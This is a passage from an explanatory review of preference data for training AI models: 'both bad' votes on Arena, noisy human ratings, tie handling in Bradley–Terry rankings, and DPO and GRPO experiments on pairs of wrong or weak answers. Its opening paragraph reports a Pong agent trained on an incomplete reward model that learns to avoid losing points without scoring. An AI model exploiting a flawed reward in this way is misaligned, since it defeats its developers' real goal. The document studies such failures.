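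A related experiment in the same paper used labels calculated from the true reward instead of human judgements. When the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, it captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely. The researchers attribute this to the way the program's behaviour changes as it trains. Comparisons between its early attempts did not cover enough of what it would do later.

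### What a "no preference" option adds

Speech-enhancement systems remove background noise from recordings. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) tested four of them with 92 volunteers. The volunteers heard two versions of the same four-second recording and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "no preference". They stated a preference in 68% of trials.

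A "no preference" option distinguishes disagreement from indifference. If 50 listeners choose A and 50 choose B, they disagree. If 10 choose A, 10 choose B and 80 have no preference, most are indifferent. A forced choice could easily produce an even split in both cases.

Listeners were least decisive about two systems, MeanFlowSE and StoRM, stating a preference between them in only 51% of trials. That figure alone doesn't show whether both systems were excellent or both were poor. The evidence that both fell short came from comparing each with clean recordings, whose quality was known. In these comparisons, listeners stated a preference in 84% of the MeanFlowSE trials and 79% of the StoRM trials, and tended to favour the clean version. Another system, MambAttention, was on average as popular as the clean recordings. The results are approximate because different pairs of systems used different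 recordings. A system can also lose to clean speech and still be good enough to use.

Letting listeners state no preference may not remove every arbitrary answer. In a separate test, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. If those who heard no difference guessed at random, listeners heard a difference in only about 55% of trials. Yet they stated a preference in 68% of the preference trials, so some may have stated preferences between clips they couldn't tell apart. This evidence is weak, however, because finding the odd clip among three may be harder than comparing two.

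### Ratings are noisy too

A rating can express that an output is bad, but people don't always give the same output the same rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

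The researchers found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35 points. They attributed 25 of these cases to the absence of any real preference, and 14 to opinions formed on the spot, which could change with whatever aspect came to mind. They attributed four more to measurement problems and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. These explanations are the researchers' interpretations. The 44 cases can't show how common such swings are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a wider search of PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person, and the ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of them.

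Ghafouri and colleagues caution that some swings in ratings reflect confusion about the task rather than a change of opinion. When a chatbot only repeated the user's prompt, one person rated the same answer 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. They interpret the 1 as a correct response to an obvious failure and the 47 as a sign that the person hadn't read carefully. They doubt that inattention explains most of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They think people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better than another.

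Ratings also vary from person to person. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one annotator's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on the seven-point scale. With that much variation, a mediocre answer can easily pass or fail wrongly if only one person rates it.

Comparisons also become unreliable when the candidates are hard to tell apart. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed people five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles. Every pair contained a new summary from each of the same two language models, and people had the option of stating no preference. They picked the same model only 46% of the time. Some switches may have been sensible because the texts differed from pair to pair.

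Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure called separability to predict when this will happen. They calculate how similar each model's outputs are to one another, take the higher figure, and subtract the similarity between the two models' outputs. If one model's summaries have an average similarity of 0.9 to each other but only 0.6 to the other model's, separability is at least 0.3. People judged more consistently when separability was high. The measure ignores quality, so it is low whether two models reliably make the same mistake or reliably give the same good answer.

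Noise in ratings is easier to remedy than the missing information in a comparison. Suppose a hand with an extra finger lowers a picture's rating by one point, and individual ratings vary around their average with a standard deviation of one point. The average of 25 independent ratings would then have a standard error of 0.2, small enough to reveal the effect of the hand. Extra comparisons between two pictures with the same flawed hand would not reveal it. However, more ratings wouldn't correct an error that all the raters shared, such as failing to notice the extra finger.

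### Evidence from poor outputs

None of these studies set out to test pairs of outputs known to be poor. The studies of paintings, chatbot answers, summaries and enhanced recordings give only indirect evidence about such pairs, and Flanigan and Si's results on indecision come from simulations. The judges in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* probably saw many bad clips, but the experiments measured how well the program learned, not how people judged those clips. The most direct evidence comes from individual cases, such as the two answers that didn't fully follow their instructions and the chatbot that repeated its prompt.

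None of the studies isolated a shared artifact, either. Researchers could do this by extending the test of additivity, which adds the same malformed hand to both pictures in a pair. They would also ask people to rate each picture. Both ratings should fall when the hands are malformed. If they didn't, the raters would have either missed the defect or not minded it, and their ratings would be no more informative about it than comparisons.

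## Votes on public platforms: when users say both answers are bad

Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots, has let voters reject both answers since April 2023. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

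Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced the site under its original name in *Chatbot Arena*. They chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply a consistent grading scale. The votes now matter for training as well as for rankings. The company behind the site, then called LMArena (2026), reported more than 5 million monthly users and said that leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Google, use its evaluations to improve their models.

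### How the ratings treat a both-bad vote

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry rating, which gives each model one score for all its answers to all prompts. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so the usual rule counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). A both-bad vote can be counted the same way. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) lists that option as "Tie (both bad)", and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, count it as half a win for each side when they rate Arena's models.

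Suppose 100 people compare two excellent models and another 100 compare two useless ones.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Tie | Both bad | Wins for the first, with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two excellent models | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Two useless models | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 50 |

If "tie" and "both are bad" votes are merged, a pair of excellent models and a pair of useless ones can have identical records. Comparisons with other models would restore some of the lost information, because the excellent models would beat the useless ones. But if every model on the site failed at some task, such as checking a long proof, no number of comparisons would reveal it in the merged record.

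*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* distinguishes both-bad votes from ordinary ties. It adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero and assumes that a both-bad vote is more likely when both real models have low scores. This supplies the zero point that ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack, so the paper treats a model's score as a measure of its absolute quality.

A voter can either press the both-bad button or pick the less bad answer, so a single vote can't record both that neither answer was good enough and which one was less bad.

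### The same models, rejected more often

Chen, Zheng and Zhu used "both are bad" votes to study whether people judge the same AI models more harshly over time. They analyzed publicly logged Arena votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. Of these 1,795,852 votes, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so more than a third of the comparisons had no winner.

The main analysis covers the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were "frozen". These were either dated versions that a company had published as fixed, or models with public, fixed weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour). The researchers compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other dates, so differences in quality between pairs could not produce a trend.

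When the same pair of models was compared over time, the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, it barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, even though the models had improved. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

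The extra "both bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed flat. Among the 2024 votes for a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time, with no trend. In the first months of the data, its share fell by as much as 9.4 points and then partly recovered, but few people voted in those months, and 92% of the votes on frozen pairs come from 2024.

The researchers then looked for explanations other than a change in the voters.

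| Votes compared | Monthly rise in both-bad votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
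| The same voter at different dates | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise remains after all these checks. Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that voters became pickier. They think people judge an answer against all the AI they have experienced, so an unchanged model looks worse as its competitors improve. Newcomers would arrive with higher standards because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere. Standards seem to rise gradually, since seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next.

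### Did voters' standards really rise?

A change in voters' prompts is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the log contains no prompt text. Someone who starts by asking for limericks may a year later ask for help with a broken program, and would then reject the same models more often without having become stricter. The difficulty labels would capture some of this change, but they are coarse, and all the recorded features of prompts and conversations together explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. Unrecorded features would have to explain much more than that to remove the trend. Limiting the comparison to frequently repeated prompts reduces the problem, but the estimated rise of 1.61 points, with a standard error of 0.96, is too imprecise to settle the matter.

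The "frozen" models may also have changed in behavior. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked gave answers of stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose weights were fixed, grew about 5.9% longer each month, even after the researchers adjusted for prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. Either the settings used to run the model had changed or people were asking it for different things.

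Some of the rise was also sudden. The both-bad share jumped by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when another new OpenAI model appeared and daily traffic grew by more than a quarter. An influx of different users or prompts could cause such jumps, but a standard that rises slowly with experience shouldn't. Without the final week, which includes the August jump, the trend is still 1.56 points a month.

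Voters may also have changed how they used the buttons. A person who saw two bad answers might at first have picked the less bad one and later got into the habit of rejecting both. This would explain the observed shift from votes for a winner to both-bad votes without any change in what the person found acceptable. The rise in both-bad votes among first recorded votes is evidence against this explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the log identifies voters by network address and some apparent newcomers will have been regular users on a new connection.

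It is therefore well established that people rejected both answers from the same pairs of models more often as time went on. Higher standards are probably part of the reason, but these data can't show how large a part. Even if only the voters changed, they might have been noticing more flaws rather than demanding more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose testing this directly by having people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers.

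### An absolute vote depends on a threshold

The paper's model of a vote makes the role of the standard explicit. If a voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q(A) and q(B) and accepts nothing below a threshold r, the voter rejects both when

max(q(A), q(B)) < r.

If two answers have qualities of 6 and 4, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first, but the same voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though the answers and their ranking are the same. A both-bad vote is absolute in that it measures the answers against a threshold outside the pair, but that threshold can differ between voters and change over time.

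*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* bases its zero point on both-bad votes. If voters get stricter each year, that zero point becomes less reliable, because a score of zero will stand for higher quality in later data than in earlier data. A training set that pools accept-or-reject labels from several years has the same problem, because it may label an answer from 2023 acceptable and an equally good one from 2024 unacceptable.

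Models that have not changed can be used to correct for drift in the votes. For each of 18 frequently judged frozen models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change in both-bad votes from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in both-bad votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction makes votes from different months comparable even if the cause of the drift is unknown, as long as it affected all the models alike. The smaller rise is not evidence that the voters changed, since harder prompts would also have affected all the models. The correction also doesn't determine which month's standard to apply, and a developer who wants to satisfy current users may prefer the latest one.

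The researchers also suggest asking judges which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. For the two pictures of the woman with the cup, a judge could then record that the first has better light but that neither is fit to use.

### What a draw says about quality

The usual rule for ties treats a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, so it moves their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on ordinary chat, 24,000 on answers that used web search, and 30,000 on questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws.

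They went through the votes in order and predicted each outcome from the current ratings, using four rating systems. The predictions became slightly more accurate when draws no longer changed the ratings. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the system. On the web-search data, for example, one system's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

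The researchers then had GPT-4.1 score the prompts in 3,000 chat votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely when a prompt scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely when it scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a draw.

Any two competent chatbots asked for the capital of France will both be right. Their tie reflects how easy the question is and doesn't show that the models are equally capable in general. The two answers may still be equally good, so someone labeling answers rather than ranking models could reasonably record them as equal.

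That reading fits draws in which both answers succeed, but Tang and colleagues code every vote as a win, a loss or a draw and do not analyse both-bad votes separately. Their draws probably include them, because ties and both-bad votes make up 35.7% of all votes in the log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu used, in the middle of the 30% to 40% range. Merging the two could hide an effect of difficulty, because easy prompts should produce more ties between good answers and hard prompts more both-bad votes. These trends could partly cancel, which might be why the draw rate hardly varied among prompts rated above 0 for difficulty. The other study offers some support, since both-bad votes made up 14.7% of votes on easy, single-question English prompts, compared with 17.2% on English prompts as a whole. A draw on a very easy prompt therefore probably means two good answers, while a draw on a hard one could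 mean two good answers or two failures.

### Why similar answers can be easier to choose between

Draws are also more common between closely related models, but voters who do choose between them favour one side more heavily than the ratings predict. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found this in the same log of 1.8 million votes, in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

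To measure the effect, they added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k · (s(A) − s(B))),

where s is a model's score and k is 1 for unrelated models. Leaving out ties, they estimated k at 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57%, and a predicted 70% into 76%.

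The Bradley–Terry model can't include such a multiplier because it follows Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. Each option can then have a single score that applies against every opponent. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about music recordings. Two recordings of the same piece differ in only a few details, so most listeners may agree on which is better. A choice between either of them and a quite different piece is a matter of taste, so listeners will divide more evenly.

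The same can happen with the cup pictures. Judges may differ in how much an extra finger bothers them. If only one picture has the finger, their choices will vary for that reason. If both have it, this source of disagreement disappears and judges choose more consistently based on the lighting. Suppose each picture's appeal varies randomly around its average with a variance of 1. The difference between two pictures then has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their variations. If the first picture's average appeal is 0.5 higher and the variations are independent, judges choose it 64% of the time. A multiplier of 1.37 would imply a correlation of 0.47 if unrelated models had a correlation of 0. At that correlation, judges choose the first picture 69% of the time.

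When both answers share a defect, its average penalty cancels out of the comparison, and so does the judges' disagreement about how bad it is. Judges can therefore agree more even though their choice gives no information about the defect. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which judges agree could increase the proportion of pairs with shared defects.

In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the estimates were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together they differ from 1, but none clearly does on its own. The result for versions depends on how votes without a winner are treated. It is 1.43 when the analysis includes plain ties but only 1.21 when it includes every kind of tie. Bakshi and colleagues found that similarly worded answers tended to produce more decisive votes, as the explanation predicts, but they could not establish the cause. For example, voters may differ in how much they like a style that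 related models share.

The effect might be even stronger in training pairs, since two answers from one model should be more alike than answers from two versions. But it may not carry over to them, because Arena's scores describe models across many prompts, while a reward model scores single answers. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in an older collection of human judgements on summaries. For two summaries from the same model, they estimated a multiplier of 1.17 in the full collection but only 1.02 in the part meant for training, and they call the test inconclusive.

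### From voters to training

Arena's voters choose to take part, and they choose what to ask. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may not resemble everyday or specialist use. Some voters may also be careless. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of the votes in an Arena dataset with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved by five places in the ranking. Nobody knows how many real votes are careless, and disagreement alone can't identify them, because careful voters can disagree too. When the same researchers asked four committed students to judge answers to open-ended questions, the students agreed little more than would be expected by chance.

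The main limitation, even with better voters, is that votes show what people preferred or rejected, but not what a model learns from those judgements. If 17% of comparisons end in "both are bad", a developer might drop them, merge them with ties, or use them to mark answers as unacceptable, but can't tell from the votes which choice would produce the best model.

A model can also win more votes while getting worse in other respects. The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* describes an experiment in which training a model on more data from the site improved its performance in Arena-style rankings but made it slightly worse on other tests. To find out what pairs of flawed answers teach, researchers have to train models on such pairs and test them against a standard that doesn't come from the same votes.

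## Training experiments with pairs of wrong or low-rated answers

When a problem has a checkable answer, researchers can discard every correct attempt, train a model on comparisons between the wrong ones, and count how often it solves new problems. In an early experiment of this kind, *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) found that the model improved a little on tasks where some wrong answers were measurably closer to the truth than others.

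### Grading wrong answers

The experiment used four tasks, each with its own rough measure of wrongness.

| Task | How close a wrong answer is |
|---|---|
| Fill three blanks in a set of linked facts | Share of blanks filled correctly |
| Find the shortest path through a network | Distance from the correct length, relative to the longest path |
| Write a biography | Share of statements that Wikipedia passages support |
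| Answer a commonsense multiple-choice question | Plausibility score from another model |

Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each answered every problem ten times, and the researchers removed the correct answers. Developers who had these measures would usually have the right answers too, so the researchers mainly used the measures to check other ways of ranking. They ranked answers by length, by how often each one recurred among the ten, and by the probability a model assigned to its own answer. They also had language models pick the less wrong of two answers or grade each answer from 0 to 5.

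On average, the rankings agreed with the measure of wrongness 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o's grades did best, at 70.9%, but only on the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most. Agreement fell to 64.1% on the half with the largest differences and to 39.3% on all pairs. It fell below 50% because GPT-4o often gave two wrong answers the same grade, which counted as a miss. Yao and colleagues dropped these ties before training.

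Very bad answers were especially hard to rank. In the fill-in-the-blank pairs whose grades differed most, GPT-4o gave the better answer the higher grade 86.7% of the time when one answer had two correct blanks and the other had one, but only 52.9% of the time when one answer had one correct blank and the other had none.

### What the model learned

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, using 4,000 pairs of wrong answers in each experiment. They ran eight versions per task, varying how they ranked the answers and whether the answers came from Llama alone or from all three models. For comparison, they trained on pairs in which a right answer was preferred to a wrong one.

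| Task | Accuracy before training | Wrong-answer pairs, average | Wrong-answer pairs, best version | Right-over-wrong pairs, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts | 55.5% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 80.5% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 22.5% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 8.0% | 12.9% | not tested |
| Commonsense | 66.9% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

On the same three tasks, the best version trained on wrong-answer pairs raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, about half the 13.4 points gained by the best version trained to prefer right answers over wrong ones. Across all eight wrong-answer versions and four tasks, the average gain was 4.5 points. Comparing that average with the 13.4 points somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it sets an average of all versions against the best one and covers an extra task.

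The test sets were small, with about 62 questions for most tasks and 38 for shortest paths, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rankings. Versions whose pairs were labeled by the measure of wrongness itself gained about 4.5 points, no more than the average, and the researchers found no significant correlation between label accuracy and the gain in correct answers. Perhaps the wide gaps in GPT-4o's grades made up for its mistakes, or perhaps training on any answers to these problems helped, for example by making the model's answers more orderly. A run with random labels would help separate these explanations.

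A judge may be able to solve a problem even when all the candidate answers are wrong. GPT-4o supplied most of the training labels, and it may have solved some of the problems before grading the attempts. Yao and colleagues found that models that did better on a task also tended to be better at ranking wrong answers to it. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from wrong answers when the judge is fairly capable, which is a more favourable case than a problem nobody can solve.

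### From paths of 8 and 11 to a path of 5

The shortest-path task shows how a comparison between wrong answers can point towards a right one. Suppose the correct path has a length of 5, the longest has a length of 17, and a model proposes paths of 8 and 11. For an answer of length L, the measure of closeness is

1 − |L − 5| / (17 − 5),

which gives 0.75 for the path of 8 and 0.50 for the path of 11. The label therefore prefers 8 to 11.

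One rule that fits this label is that shorter paths are better. It also ranks 5 above 8, even though the data contained no answer of 5, so a model that learns this rule from many such pairs may start finding correct paths. In one of the paper's examples, the original model found a path of length 6, one trained version found one of length 5, and another found the correct path, of length 4. But a model could also satisfy the rule by reporting an impossible length of 3, which is exactly as wrong as 7 under the formula.

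Suppose instead that both proposed paths use a link that doesn't exist. The label still prefers the path of length 8 to the one of length 11, but it contains no information about the false link, just as a preference for the better-lit of two pictures contains none about a sixth finger that appears in both. The success of training on wrong answers is therefore compatible with the problem of shared artifacts, since the model could learn from path length because the two answers differed in length.

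Training can also bring a model's wrong answers closer to the correct ones without consistently raising its accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested the models trained on shortest paths on a related task, finding the maximum flow through a network. The average closeness of the wrong answers rose from 0.11 to between 0.15 and 0.35, but accuracy went from 6.9% to between 4.9% and 10.9%.

The method did not help on two question sets for which the researchers had no measure of how wrong an answer was. Accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions fell from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5%. Accuracy on college science problems was 10.5% before training, and three of the four trained versions scored lower. The wrong answers to these questions may not have differed in any useful way, or GPT-4o may have failed to detect the differences.

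### When a whole group of answers fails

Similar cases arise in reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems. A common method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes an answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group of only wrong answers provides no training signal, because every answer's reward equals the group average. In an experiment with 16 answers per problem, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that nearly 45% of groups contained only wrong answers early in training, and about 35% still did at the end. Ranking the wrong answers would let training use these groups.

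But a finer reward can also reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the correct path again has length 5, the model proposes paths of length 8, 11, 11 and 14, and the reward is minus the excess length. The rewards are −3, −6, −6 and −9, with an average of −6. The path of length 8 scores 3 above the average, so GRPO makes this wrong answer more likely.

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by keeping the number it subtracts at or above the lowest reward that counts as correct. In the path example, that minimum is 0, so the results are −3, −6, −6 and −9, and training makes all four answers less likely, the worst one most strongly. Once the group's average rises above that minimum, the method compares good answers with one another as usual.

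Garg and colleagues trained models based on Qwen3-8B to judge solutions to maths or programming problems. Models trained on one subject did better on the other when they were trained with the threshold. The threshold also counteracts errors from estimating the average with few samples, so the result doesn't show how much harm came from rewarding the least bad failures.

Unlike GRPO, DPO can satisfy a preference for one wrong answer, 8, over another, 11, without making 8 more likely, as likelihood displacement shows. Such a pair is useful if the model learns which changes improve an answer, but an update that only reinforces the reasoning that leads to 8 may leave the model with a better wrong answer.

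### The size of the quality gap

Most chatbot prompts have no single correct answer, so researchers usually describe a pair by its answers' ratings. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between language models' ratings of the chosen and rejected answers. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. Training on pairs with larger gaps was faster and produced better chatbots.

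*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that the best pairs usually combined a chosen answer two standard deviations above the average reward with a rejected one two below it. Pairs with small reward gaps did poorly, though none made the model worse than its SFT starting point. For image generators, *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) scored four images per prompt. Training on the pair with the largest gap worked best, training on the pair with the smallest gap did worst, and training on all six pairs gave results in between.

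However, these experiments don't isolate the effect of the rating gap, because a large gap usually requires a good chosen answer. One of Pang and colleagues' examples asks how many days a cat's egg takes to hatch. The chosen answer, which explains that cats don't lay eggs, is rated 9 and the rejected answer of two to three weeks is rated 1, an 8-point gap that two bad answers couldn't have on a ten-point scale.

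*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately. With the rejected answer fixed at the lowest quality, the quality of the chosen answer had a dominant effect on the results. With the chosen answer fixed at the highest quality, changing the quality of the rejected one produced no steady trend. Both changes alter the gap in quality between the two answers, but only the first had a clear effect, which suggests that the chosen answer's own quality matters too.

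### Two good answers or two bad ones

In an appendix, Pang and colleagues tried to test absolute quality directly. They selected 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high rating and 2,000 in which both had the same low rating, then trained two models on each set with DPO. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

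| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 2.39% |
| 2,000 pairs, both rated high | 2.68% | 4.20% |
| 2,000 pairs, both rated low | 2.88% | 3.27% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 9.37% | 5.14% |

The starting models are versions that Pang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. Their description of the set-up implies that the appendix test started from the same versions, though its table labels them only "Base". In another table, they list the starting Llama's win rate as 3.43%.

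Training on either the high-rated or the low-rated pairs left Llama slightly below its starting score and Mistral slightly above. The high-rated pairs gave better results for Mistral but not for Llama. The reported standard errors are about 1 point for the starting Llama, 0.4 for the starting Mistral, and 0.6 to 0.9 for Mistral after various kinds of preference training, so the differences between high-rated and low-rated pairs are too small to interpret. Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than the effect of the quality gap within a pair, but their results barely support that.

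A more basic limitation of the test is that equal ratings give no reason to call either answer chosen. DPO then learns from labels that may be arbitrary, which would teach the model little whether the answers were good or bad. A test of flawed pairs needs a real preference between two poor answers, like the preference for the better-lit picture with six fingers.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to this test in *AIR*. They had language models rate answers from 0 to 9 and trained a version of Llama 3.1 with DPO. The best pairs had a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points, had high ratings for both answers, and included answers from both other models and the one being trained. Choosing pairs by all three rules raised the average benchmark score by 2.46 points, though this figure doesn't show how much the high ratings contributed. The study is still better evidence on absolute quality than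 the appendix test because it used pairs with a preference to learn. It didn't isolate shared defects, though, since the answers in a low-rated pair may have the same fault, have different faults, or merely be dull.

### Imitating the less bad answer

Pang and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't throw away pairs with small rating gaps. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the pairs with larger gaps. It then switches to SFT for pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, so the model imitates the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. This avoids likelihood displacement, which can be severe when two answers are very similar.

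On UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fell below the threshold. With MixDPO, Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.42%, compared with 9.37% for ordinary DPO. Mistral's was 7.67%, compared with 5.14%. But on Arena-Hard, another test with a language model as judge, Llama scored lower with MixDPO (16.6%) than with DPO (20.4%).

The benefit probably doesn't come from the preferences in these pairs. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest gap in the data, so the pairs below it appear to be ties. All their examples of the smallest gaps have identical ratings, such as two answers to "Hello! How have you been?" that are both rated 7. If neither answer is better, imitating the chosen one is ordinary SFT on an answer that happens to have that label, and whether it helps depends on how good the answer is.

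Imitating the preferred output is risky when both candidates are poor, because it makes everything in that output more likely, including its flaws. With the two cup pictures, DPO mostly teaches the model about the light, because the malformed hands appear in both and largely cancel. Imitating the better-lit picture also teaches the model to draw the sixth finger. Suppose 60% of a generator's pictures have malformed hands. If 80% of the pictures it imitates have them too, training pushes its rate towards 80%, however much worse the rejected pictures were. If only 30% of the imitated pictures have them, training pushes the rate down towards 30%.

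When Pang and colleagues trained Llama to imitate all the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, without DPO, its win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%. Mistral's rose slightly, from 2.39% to 2.86%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers were not good enough for SFT. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) estimates, based on Arena's ratings, that about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback came from a model weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A weaker model's answer can still be useful in a comparison, but a stronger model that imitates it may copy its weaknesses.

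MixDPO's win rate also depended on how many answers the model imitated, and which ones. Raising the threshold to 1 point increased the number of imitated answers to 18,653 and reduced the win rate to 6.48%. At 1.5 points, the model imitated 30,653 answers and its win rate was 3.80%, about the same as before any preference training. In another test, the researchers swapped the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps with the next tenth, so that the model imitated answers from the second group. The win rate was 8.72%, lower than ordinary DPO's.

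MixDPO did outperform DPO with a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a different dataset, reaching 29.47% compared with 19.53% when GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings. A good starting model therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from imitation, but Pang and colleagues didn't test imitation of answers known to be poor. Their method uses only the difference between two ratings, so it treats a pair rated 9 and 9 the same as a pair rated 2 and 2. A developer could use the ratings themselves to imitate the chosen answer from the first pair and leave out the one from the second.

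## Training experiments with pairs weaker than the model being trained

Imitating a weaker model's answers usually makes a model worse, but learning to prefer those answers to even weaker ones can make it better. The main evidence comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that Arena's voters rated about as highly as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, or higher. They then trained two Llama chat models on the rest, using either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight standard benchmarks of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge.

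| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Geng and colleagues call the quality gap between two answers the delta. Their hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the model can already produce, so imitating it hurts the model or at best doesn't help.
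2. Training the model to prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one makes the model better than the chosen answer.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a failed experiment can't refute it. But a developer needs to know which pairs work.

### Three bold headings against two

Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer so that they could control it exactly. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. The researchers had the model write answers with a fixed number of headings, checked the counts with a program, and trained the model on these answers in several ways.

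| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

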